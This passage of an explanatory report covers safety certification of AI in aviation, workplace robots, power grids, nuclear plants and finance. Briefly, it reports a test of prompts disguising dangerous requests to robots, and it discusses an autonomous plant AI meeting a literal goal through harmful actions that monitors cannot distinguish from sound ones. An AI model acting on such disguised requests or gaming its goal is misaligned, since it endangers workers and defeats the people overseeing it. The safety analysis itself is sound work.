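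Suppose an obstacle-warning network would prevent one fatal helicopter crash a year, so that a five-year delay would allow five crashes. If early release carried a 10% chance of a hidden fault that caused two crashes before regulators grounded the fleet, as happened with the 737 MAX, it would cause an expected 0.2 crashes, far fewer than waiting would allow. A network that recommends a cruising altitude saves fuel but prevents hardly any crashes, so with the same risk of a hidden fault, early release would be expected to cause more crashes than it prevented. The FAA's plan to start with lower-risk flying makes sense, but regulators should also give priority to AI that addresses a common cause of death.

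The benefit of AI also has to be measured against what conventional software can do. Garmin's Autoland, for example, can land a small aircraft by itself if the pilot is incapacitated. The FAA certified it in 2020, four years before the agency published its AI roadmap. Autoland was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure.

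## What makes robots that work near people hard to certify?

A large robot arm can kill someone, so for decades factories have kept most of these arms behind fences. Manufacturers now want robots that share aisles with workers and do whatever someone asks, and a fence would prevent that.

### Fences, distances and forces

A typical robot cell has a fence with a gate. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the robot, and emergency stop buttons do the same. These safeguards don't depend on the program that controls the robot's movements, so a fault in that program might ruin a product but shouldn't injure anyone outside the fence.

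Two other methods let people come closer. In one, called speed and separation monitoring, scanners track how far away people are, and the robot must stop before anyone can reach it. Suppose an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to brake. It travels about 0.3 metres in that time. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a speed safety engineers commonly assume, covers 0.8 metres. The arm must therefore begin stopping when the person is at least 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

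Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch someone, but only with limited force. A 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, gives limits for each part of the body. If the robot traps a hand against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit for a brief knock is twice as high.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Experts from more than 20 countries spent almost eight years revising it before the new edition came out in early 2025, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2, which is now three times as long as before, is for companies that install and use the robots. The new edition specifies the safety functions a robot needs and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, with stricter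 requirements for the heavier, faster class, which includes most industrial robots. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the new edition includes a test for measuring the maximum force of robots in the lighter class.

The Robot Report adds that Part 1 now contains the safety requirements for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in ISO/TS 15066. IDEC points out that the standard has replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that can safely bump into someone becomes dangerous if it is holding a knife, so a manufacturer can't make an arm safe for every job. Part 1 therefore treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and the company that installs it has to assess the whole job, including the tool, the material and the people nearby.

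### Who gets hurt

US records suggest that fences protect workers well except when someone has to go inside them. Larry Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in those 26 years. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen later searched the severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022 and found 77 robot accidents. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. The total is small for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots, but the reports leave out states that run their own safety programmes. Nobody knows how many hours people spent near the robots, so the data can't show whether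 mobile robots are more dangerous than fixed ones.

Robots can also contribute to injuries without touching anyone. Gordon Burtch and colleagues compared Amazon warehouses and found that those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. The robots bring shelves to the workers, who walk less but repeat the same movements more often. This repetition is a likely reason for the additional minor injuries. Certifying the robot wouldn't reveal this problem because the robot is working as designed.

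### What changes when the robot moves around and takes orders

Engineers know how far a fixed arm can reach, so they only have to assess the few metres around it, but a mobile robot encounters ramps, blind corners and forklifts. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, according to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA. ISO lists its general standard for industrial mobile robots as a working draft. The United States is further ahead, with a three-part standard. The last part covers the responsibilities of companies that use the robots, and ANSI dates it to 2026.

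Spoken orders cause a more basic problem, because the assessment that ISO 10218 requires starts from a known job. If workers can ask a robot to fetch anything, the installer has to consider every object in the building, including box cutters and bleach. If the robot learned its movements from data, nobody can predict exactly how it will carry out an order.

A separate safety system can still enforce simple rules, just as a temperature trip can protect a battery whose charging an AI controls. In a simulated warehouse described by Farrell and colleagues, a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a worker, using limits based on the standards for collaborative robots. This rule is useful whatever the robot is told to do, but it wouldn't stop the robot from putting a heavy box on an unstable shelf.

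### A robot that falls over when the power goes off

Most of these protections end by stopping the robot and cutting its power. A fixed arm's brakes then hold it still, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so without power it falls. If a 90-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 700 joules, compared with the 5 joules of kinetic energy in a 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second.

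Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the American company tried to make its humanoid, Digit, safe to work near people. Agility first added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if it lost contact with the controller, which created a new hazard. The company then put a safety computer inside the robot and gave it a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. The safety computer supports functions at performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Agility decided this still wasn't enough to protect people nearby and put its deployed robots behind barriers.

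It designed the latest model, Digit 5, to work without them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that when the robot detects a person, it can move aside, stop or sit down. Sitting serves roughly the same purpose as a fixed arm's brakes, because a seated robot doesn't have far to fall. But sitting down takes time. If it took two seconds, a person could walk 3.2 metres before the robot finished, so the robot would have to start when the person was farther away than that. In a busy aisle, it might spend much of the day sitting. It might also be unable to sit down safely if a leg motor had failed.

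Agility's humanoid robot Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, so its safety depends partly on a neural network. If the network misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, it will not trigger the robot to sit down. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Even if none of them had seriously injured anyone, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that such injuries happen less than once every 22,000 hours. The earlier models also needed barriers, so their record is very weak evidence about the safety of working beside people.

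No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The first will be ISO 25785-1, which ISO listed as a committee draft under consultation in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so it could be ready around mid-2028.

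The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover homes or shops. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install the robots. Novanta, which is helping to write the standard, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This allows new designs, but assessors will have to judge more of the evidence themselves. Researchers have also studied standards less than the robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety.

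### How a model turns words into motion

Many of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In a demonstration described in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, someone asked a humanoid to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. Such a model typically works as follows:

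1. It converts the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers.
2. A large network, usually trained first on images and text from the internet, connects the words to the scene, such as by working out which object is the watering can.
3. The model produces one movement or a short sequence of them. Google's RT-2, an early example, divided each kind of movement into 256 steps and predicted them one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. Some newer models start from random numbers and gradually refine them into a smooth motion.
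4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and starts again.

To teach the model movement, engineers mostly give it recordings of people operating robots by remote control. It learns to imitate movements that completed the task, but no step in this training checks whether a movement is safe.

### Why a high success rate doesn't mean a robot is safe

In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had sorted metal brackets on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. One model tracked the work while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the pace or the number of trials, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At one pick a minute, a 96% success rate would mean about 19 failed picks in an eight-hour shift. If the 96% came from 48 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could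 plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

The figure also doesn't measure injuries. A robot that hits a worker's arm while moving a bracket to the right box still counts as having succeeded.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks. The same model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts but swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). In Google DeepMind's results for an earlier version, Gemini Robotics 2, a humanoid picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in 45.7%, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The Mercedes-Benz robot repeated one job, so its 96% success rate is a poor guide to how often a robot that accepts any instruction would succeed.

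*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety separately. It tested 24 models in two existing simulators, one with tabletop tasks and one with kitchens, and checked every movement against up to eight kinds of rule. A model broke a rule if, for example, it pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres or tilted a cup more than 15 degrees while carrying it. The rules applied only where they made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

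Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but even these broke a rule in 18% to 28% of their attempts. In the kitchens, 38% to 56% of each model's successful attempts broke at least one rule. Models that performed better weren't always safer. On the tabletop, GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but it followed all the rules in only 72.0% of attempts, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B.

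Many of these violations would be trivial, such as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. The scenes contained no people, so the results can't predict how often a robot would injure someone. The 200-newton limit is loosely based on ISO/TS 15066 but is higher than the 140 newtons allowed for a trapped hand, so a robot could pass this test and still press too hard on a person. The test does show that developers can improve safety if they measure it. On one set of tasks, Fan and colleagues raised a model's safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8% by training it to prefer attempts that followed the rules.

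The three AI models that Wang (2026) tested were much too inaccurate to watch for dangerous movements in place of a scanner that measures distance. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* gave the models images of robots and asked whether the robot was clear of everything, already touching something or about to. The best score was 56% out of a possible 100%, and adding depth information didn't reliably help.

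Someone could also talk a robot into doing something harmful. Google DeepMind released a test with hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous requests as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. The 99.5% score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

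### What European and Chinese rules will require

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. For most machines, manufacturers can still assess their own compliance. But if a safety function uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before sale. This applies to a neural network that detects people and keeps learning, but not to a light curtain that stops an arm. The wording is less clear on whether it covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. That could matter to Agility, which plans to expand in Europe early in 2027 with a robot that uses AI to detect people.

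The Regulation also requires that the control systems of self-evolving or autonomous machines not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. This rule is easy to apply to a robot that sorts brackets. If a robot takes spoken orders, the manufacturer would have to either define its task very broadly, which makes the risks harder to assess, or restrict the orders the robot accepts. Restricting the orders seems the more realistic way to get such a robot approved.

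The EU's AI Act was also going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, so manufacturers would have faced two overlapping sets of requirements. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to amend the Act so that machinery makers follow the Machinery Regulation instead, and the European Commission can add AI requirements to that regulation. This avoids duplicate assessments, but the AI Act's more detailed requirements, such as those on training data and human oversight, will apply to robots only if the Commission adds them.

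China is planning mandatory standards for humanoid robots, while ISO's standards are voluntary. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for these robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards on subjects including mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethics standard would require users to confirm intimate physical contact before it happens, and would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter. The ministry is consulting on whether to start writing these standards, so manufacturers don't yet have technical limits to design for.

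## How much control can AI be given over power grids and nuclear plants?

A power grid needs constant control. Supply has to match demand from second to second because the wires store almost no energy. The spinning generators in power stations store a little. If demand exceeds supply, they release some of that energy by slowing down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America.

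Just after a power station fails, the frequency falls by

*f₀ΔP* / (2*E*)

hertz per second, where *f₀* is the normal frequency, *ΔP* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the machines that are still spinning. Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses 1,500 megawatts while those machines store 150,000 megawatt-seconds. The frequency starts falling by 0.25 hertz per second. Britain's grid automatically disconnects some customers at 48.8 hertz, which it would reach in about five seconds if nothing slowed the fall. Batteries and power station controllers respond within that time by following simple fixed rules. An operator couldn't read an AI's advice and act on it that quickly.

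A sudden loss of demand causes the opposite problem. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. On 22 July 2026 it lost 3.8 gigawatts of demand when data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected, the largest such event in its history, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*. A model trained on PJM's earlier records would have had no example of a loss that large.

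Operators also follow a rule called N−1, under which the loss of any single line, transformer or generator must not overload the rest of the grid or start a collapse. After such a loss, they must prepare the grid for another, typically within 30 minutes, which leaves them some time to consider advice from an AI system.

### Which uses are in service

| Time available | Decision | What AI can do | Status in 2026 |
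|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | How much power customers will need and wind and sun will supply | Forecast it | In daily service |
| Hours to days | Which power stations to start | Speed up the usual optimisation program | Mostly research |
| Minutes to hours | How to relieve an overloaded line | Suggest actions to operators | Trials and some early use |
| Seconds or less | How to correct frequency and voltage | Act directly | Research and prototypes |

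Forecasting is the most mature use of AI in power grids. Britain's control room, for example, uses it to forecast solar generation. The reserves that grid operators hold give some protection against a bad forecast.

Grid operators can also use AI safely in scheduling if a conventional program produces the final schedule. In 2021 Álinson Xavier and colleagues trained models on past schedules to give an optimisation program hints, such as a good starting point. The program found schedules 4.3 times faster on average and could still guarantee they were optimal. A bad hint would waste computing time but wouldn't produce an unsafe schedule.

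AI tools that advise operators are at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that could give operators recommendations at critical moments, but this isn't evidence that they are routinely used. TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, has developed GridOptions, which suggests how to rearrange connections in substations to relieve congestion the next day. In 2025 California's grid operator was preparing to pilot a language model that reads reports of equipment outages. Researchers at NREL, a US Department of Energy laboratory, have proposed eGridGPT, a language model to support control room staff.

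PJM expects that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight", according to its account of its experiments, *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In October 2026, PJM held its first summit on applying AI to its work, where board member Le Xie called for "responsible optimism", according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026).

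A Chinese prototype came closer to automatic control. In 2020 Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described software in the control centre of Jiangsu province's electricity company. Every five minutes it received data from the control system and, in less than a second, worked out how to correct voltages and reduce losses. They tested its decisions in simulations of real grid conditions. These tests are much weaker evidence than a long record of controlling the grid would be.

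There seems to be no public inventory of AI in control rooms, so the table may miss some uses. It also leaves out battery owners' bidding software, because grid operators don't run it.

### Checking a switching action

An AI that suggests actions doesn't have to be reliable if something else can reject the bad ones. Suppose a city draws 900 megawatts through four lines that share the load equally, so each carries 225. Three of the lines can carry 500 megawatts, but the fourth is old and can carry only 200. A check could work like this:

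1. The AI proposes disconnecting the old line.
2. A conventional power-flow program, which solves the physical equations of the network, calculates the new flows. The other three lines would carry 300 megawatts each, well within their limits.
3. The program removes each of those lines in turn. The remaining two would carry 450 megawatts each, which is still acceptable. It also tests the loss of every transformer and generator.
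4. An operator looks at the proposal and the results, and accepts or rejects it.

If the city drew 1,050 megawatts, losing another line would put 525 on each of the remaining two, so the program would reject the proposal no matter how confident the AI was.

The check can still go out of date. If the operator accepts the proposal 20 minutes later, when demand has risen to 1,020 megawatts, one more failure would put 510 megawatts on each remaining line. The program should therefore repeat the check just before the switch opens.

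The check also covers only one failure at a time. If two of the lines hang from the same towers, a storm could bring down both and leave the third with all 900 megawatts. Testing every pair of failures takes much longer, because a grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs. At a hundredth of a second per test, one processor would finish the single failures in under two minutes and the pairs in almost six days. Engineers therefore pick out the pairs most likely to fail together, and they can overlook some.

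A standard power-flow program calculates only how power will flow once the grid has settled. Checking whether generators stay in step and voltages hold up during the first few seconds after a failure takes a slower and more detailed simulation. The program also needs accurate data, because if a disconnected line is listed as in service, it will calculate flows for the wrong network.

The operator is supposed to catch what the program misses, but after hundreds of suggestions that passed every test, the operator may check less carefully, a problem known as automation complacency. It would help if the screen showed what the program had not tested, such as the two lines on shared towers.

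### What the research results support

The French grid operator RTE has organised competitions in which AI agents run a simulated grid, mostly by changing how lines connect inside substations. An agent fails if the grid collapses. In 2023 Malte Lehna and colleagues studied a strong entry that used reinforcement learning, along with a version that followed rules. They changed the agents to favour actions that would keep the grid stable if it lost a line, and to return the grid to its normal layout afterwards. These changes improved the rule-based agent's performance by 27%. It then did about as well as the reinforcement learning agent, which still needed clearly less computing time.

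Much of that improvement came from N−1, a rule engineers have used for decades. The result supports using AI to find promising actions quickly more than it supports trusting AI to judge which ones are safe.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the calculations. One common task, called optimal power flow, is to find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that stays within the grid's physical limits. A neural network can answer almost instantly, but its answer may overload a line. In 2020 Andreas Venzke and colleagues studied such networks on model grids with up to 300 nodes. They calculated the worst violation of the limits that a network could produce anywhere in a range of demand, and found it was up to about ten times as large as the worst violation found by testing sample inputs.

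The worst predictions came at the edges of the training range, which matters because a grid is most likely to be in trouble when demand is very high or very low. Training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced the problem.

Another solution is to correct the network's answer before anyone uses it. In 2021 Priya Donti and colleagues added a step that adjusts the output to satisfy the physical equations and limits. In tests on a 57-node grid, the corrected answers stayed within the limits, and the method ran roughly ten times faster than a conventional solver. This makes learned solvers more useful for comparing many options, but the final check of a switching action should still use the physical equations directly, so that it doesn't repeat the AI's mistakes.

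### The 2003 blackout

Software without AI can also mislead operators. On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force traced its origin to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working at 2.14 pm. The software gave no sign that it had failed, so operators saw no new alarms and assumed that the grid was fine. They remained unaware of the failure for more than an hour.

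Three major lines then failed between 3.05 and 3.41 pm after touching trees. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so even a perfect comparison of flows with line limits would have shown plenty of spare capacity. Neighbouring companies telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't realise how serious they were. A fourth major line disconnected just before 4.06 pm, and the failures spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout.

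A second safeguard was out of action. The regional coordinator had a program that estimated the state of the whole grid, but an analyst had turned off its automatic runs while fixing a problem and forgotten to turn them back on. Without a correct estimate, the coordinator couldn't properly check what the next failure would do.

AI could also fail without the operator noticing. Suppose a model normally finds two or three unusual sensor readings a day. If it stops receiving data, or drifts until it no longer recognises faults, the operator simply sees no alerts. A regular test signal would reveal the first problem, as it would have in Ohio. The operator could only detect the second by feeding in examples of real faults and checking whether the model still finds them.

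### What regulators and grid operators say

After the blackout, Congress made grid reliability standards mandatory in the United States. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can penalise companies that break them.

In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC told the Department of Energy that AI has the potential to support reliability. But NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, which cover the security of computers that monitor or control the grid, "say nothing at all either for or against" AI, according to a post on Energy Central. Utilities therefore have to work out how rules written for conventional software apply to AI.

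One of those rules, CIP-010, requires utilities to record the configuration of protected computers and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record. For example, a tool that ranks alarms might start putting a transformer fault tenth instead of first, even though the software version on the utility's computer stays the same. The utility could detect such a change by rerunning a fixed set of old alarms every day and comparing the rankings.

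NERC has acted more forcefully on the electricity demand that AI creates. In May 2026 it issued an alert about data centres and similar customers, requiring seven actions from companies. It had seen demand drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). An AI adviser wouldn't solve that problem, which is one reason the alert addresses protection and control equipment.

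FERC has treated AI mainly as an access issue. Its staff's 2026 security audit report raised the use of AI tools under CIP-004-7, which governs who can reach protected systems and information, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Access controls matter even for a tool that only summarises documents, because it may need to read network diagrams that an attacker would find useful, but they don't show whether the tool's advice is right.

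The Department of Energy funds AI for the grid and also warns about its risks. In April 2024 it published a risk assessment that named four kinds: unintentional AI failures, attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and compromised AI suppliers. The department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked on HADREC, a project that applies reinforcement learning to emergency grid control. Such a system might decide which customers to disconnect to stop a voltage collapse. A mistake could black out a hospital unnecessarily or let the collapse continue.

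**European grid operators** mostly start their AI projects with systems that advise people, though they have no single position on how much control to give AI. RTE and TenneT take part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power, rail and air traffic networks. It studies both AI that assists people and AI that acts under their supervision. An international working group at CIGRE, an association of power system engineers, studied AI in grid operation from 2022 to 2024 and considered AI a possible remedy for data overload and the growing mental load on operators. Advice helps with these problems only if it replaces some of the information on operators' screens.

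### The joint guidance on operational technology

The most detailed official advice for grid companies covers other industries too. In December 2025 CISA and eight partner agencies published four principles for using AI with operational technology:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely.
2. Consider whether it suits the task, and whether an established technology would do the job.
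3. Set up governance, testing and clear responsibilities.
4. Build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies distinguish between machine learning that makes predictions from plant data, which companies already use near equipment, and large language models, which the agencies expect to see mostly in business systems. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible answers.

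They also urge caution about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can get worse before operators notice it. They advise limiting such control when no human is in the loop, and adding points at which a person must step in. This is sensible for a slow process such as heating a tank. But for a frequency drop that lasts five seconds, a response that waits for approval would come too late, so the practical choice is a conventional controller or an AI with fixed limits on what it can do.

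Companies should decide in advance when to return to a system without AI. Suppose a grid operator's AI forecasts of solar output are usually off by 300 megawatts, and forecasts from its older method are off by 600. The operator could switch back whenever the AI's average error over a day exceeds the older method's. This works only if the older method keeps running and staff still know how to use it. A daily average is also too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the operator needs a second rule, such as rejecting any forecast that exceeds the panels' total capacity.

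The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. A wind farm, for example, might send its turbine readings through a device that physically can't transmit data back. An attacker who took over the AI could then make it give false maintenance advice but couldn't reach the turbines through that link.

The same design prevents the AI from controlling anything, because a controller has to send commands back. One-way links therefore suit forecasts and advice. A company that wants AI to adjust voltages needs a restricted return path, perhaps one that accepts only a single number within a fixed range.

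The guidance is voluntary, so a utility can legally ignore it unless a regulator or contract imposes the same requirements. The agencies admit that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for operational technology. Buyers can still use the guidance in negotiations, for instance to insist on being able to turn off AI features built into a supplier's controller.

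### Why nuclear plants need two kinds of evidence

A nuclear reactor is easier to shut down than a grid, but shutting it down doesn't end the danger. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the fuel still has to be cooled. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and roughly 15 megawatts after a day.

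In Britain, the case for a computer-based safety system needs two parts, according to Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator. Production excellence means showing that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from specification to finished system. Independent confidence building means that other people thoroughly assess whether the system is fit for purpose. Each part covers some of the other's weaknesses, because careful developers still make mistakes and outside testers can miss them.

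The main protection system at the Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, uses software. Independent analysts checked that the machine code in the system's memory matched the source code. The station also has a second protection system that doesn't rely on software.

AI weakens both parts of the case. There is no settled good practice for developing it, and Adelard warns that any definition of good practice could soon be out of date. Even perfect compliance with one would prove less than it does for conventional software, where engineers can find faults at each stage of development that were introduced in the stage before. They cannot inspect a neural network's trained weights for faults in that way.

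The lack of traceability also weakens the evidence from independent assessors. They could repeat the Sizewell B comparison and confirm that the computer runs the network exactly as its developers supplied it, but that wouldn't show whether the network gives the right answers. They would have to rely mostly on testing. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. At ten minutes each, that would take one simulator about seven months, and a retrained network would need new tests.

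### Why limited control comes first

Nuclear plants can already use AI to look up information. In November 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon in California announced a generative AI tool that helps staff search the plant's documents. Such a tool can't move a control rod, but it can leave out a warning from a maintenance procedure, and operators need enough time and knowledge to notice the omission. Adelard points out that a company may adopt AI to get more work done or employ less skilled people, which would make these errors harder to catch.

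For AI that acts, Adelard's advice to start with limited control makes sense because most of the difficulties at lower levels also occur at higher ones. An assurance method that fails for one valve is unlikely to work for a whole plant. Early trials could also use equipment with no safety role, so that a failure would cost money but wouldn't endanger anyone.

Suppose an AI sets the speed of a pump that cools a plant's offices. A conventional circuit keeps the speed between 60% and 100%, and an operator can override it. Engineers can test the pump across that range to show that no setting causes harm, the simplest of the three safety claims. They can also learn how often the AI makes poor choices, how its performance drifts, and whether operators notice.

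Suppose a fully autonomous AI is restarting a plant after maintenance and begins by reducing the flow in one cooling circuit. This might be the first step of an efficient plan that no engineer had thought of, or it might be a mistake. Adelard expects that people and monitors will often be unable to tell which. Stopping the AI every time it does something unusual would remove most of the benefit of its autonomy, but waiting to see what it does next may leave too little time to step in.

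The AI's goal is also harder to write down. An instruction to restart the plant as quickly as possible without exceeding any temperature limit doesn't forbid repeatedly heating and cooling a pipe until the metal cracks. A human operator would know not to do that. Engineers don't have to anticipate every bad plan for the office pump, because the circuit restricts the AI to speeds they have already tested.

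## What goes wrong when financial firms rely on AI models?

A market changes when firms install new AI models, whereas the water in a cooling circuit behaves the same way when an AI controls the pump. This is because prices depend on what other people do, and those people react. Suppose a model finds that a share usually rises on the last day of the month. If enough firms buy a day early to profit from this, the rise moves to the day before and the model stops working, because it learned from data recorded before firms traded on its predictions.

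When people can choose whether to accept a model's price, errors that would otherwise average out can cause losses. Suppose a company's model values half of all houses $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth sell only when the offer is too high, so the company overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys, even though its model is right on average. The American property company Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021 after concluding that it couldn't forecast prices well enough, and wrote down its houses by $304 million in one quarter. Sellers' choices may have caused only part of that loss.

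The harm is mostly financial, but it can spread. A firm that sells in a hurry lowers the value of other firms' assets, and a bank that loses money may lend less. A crisis can start with one firm's faulty software or with many firms' models selling at the same time. Models may also learn to keep prices unfairly high, which would cost customers a little on every trade but wouldn't cause a crisis.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

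On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of unintended trading. Its software followed written rules and contained no AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) account of the failure, describes a series of small mistakes.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused the function's old on-switch. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

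When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails naming the old function that morning, but staff didn't normally review messages of that type. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too.

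Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares. The account that collected these trades had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Senior staff saw the positions building up in the account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm.

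The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under that rule, according to the SEC (2013).

A check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have stopped Knight's trading early. The same check would work if an AI had chosen the orders, just as a charging limit protects a battery whatever an AI requests. But AI would make faults harder to diagnose, and Knight's engineers couldn't find theirs in time even though they could read the code.

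### How banks check their models

Banks use models to estimate who will repay a loan, what a bond is worth and how much they could lose in a bad month. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. From 2011, American banks managed this risk by following a guidance letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

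The new guidance keeps the main parts of the old approach. A bank maintains an inventory of its models so it knows what it depends on. Before a model's first use, reviewers normally validate it by examining its assumptions and data and comparing its predictions with real results. The bank then monitors the model, because customers and markets change. The reviewers need the expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

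Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 do instead of the expected 200. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely produce more than about 230. Reviewers have to work out whether the model is wrong or whether something affected many borrowers at once, such as the closure of a large local employer. Recalibration might fix a faulty model, but it would do little about a shared shock.

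The guidance also asks banks to consider risk across all their models, since several may share the same data or assumptions. But each bank looks only at its own models, so it can't see whether 50 competitors rely on the same assumption.

SR 26-2 isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Conventional machine learning is still covered, so the guidance applies to a model that prices bonds but not to a much more complex AI agent that trades them. Software that only follows fixed rules is also excluded, so the guidance probably wouldn't have applied to a router like Knight's.

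The regulators expect a bank's general risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out. An article in American Banker criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out how to handle AI agents themselves. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about generative AI and agents, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

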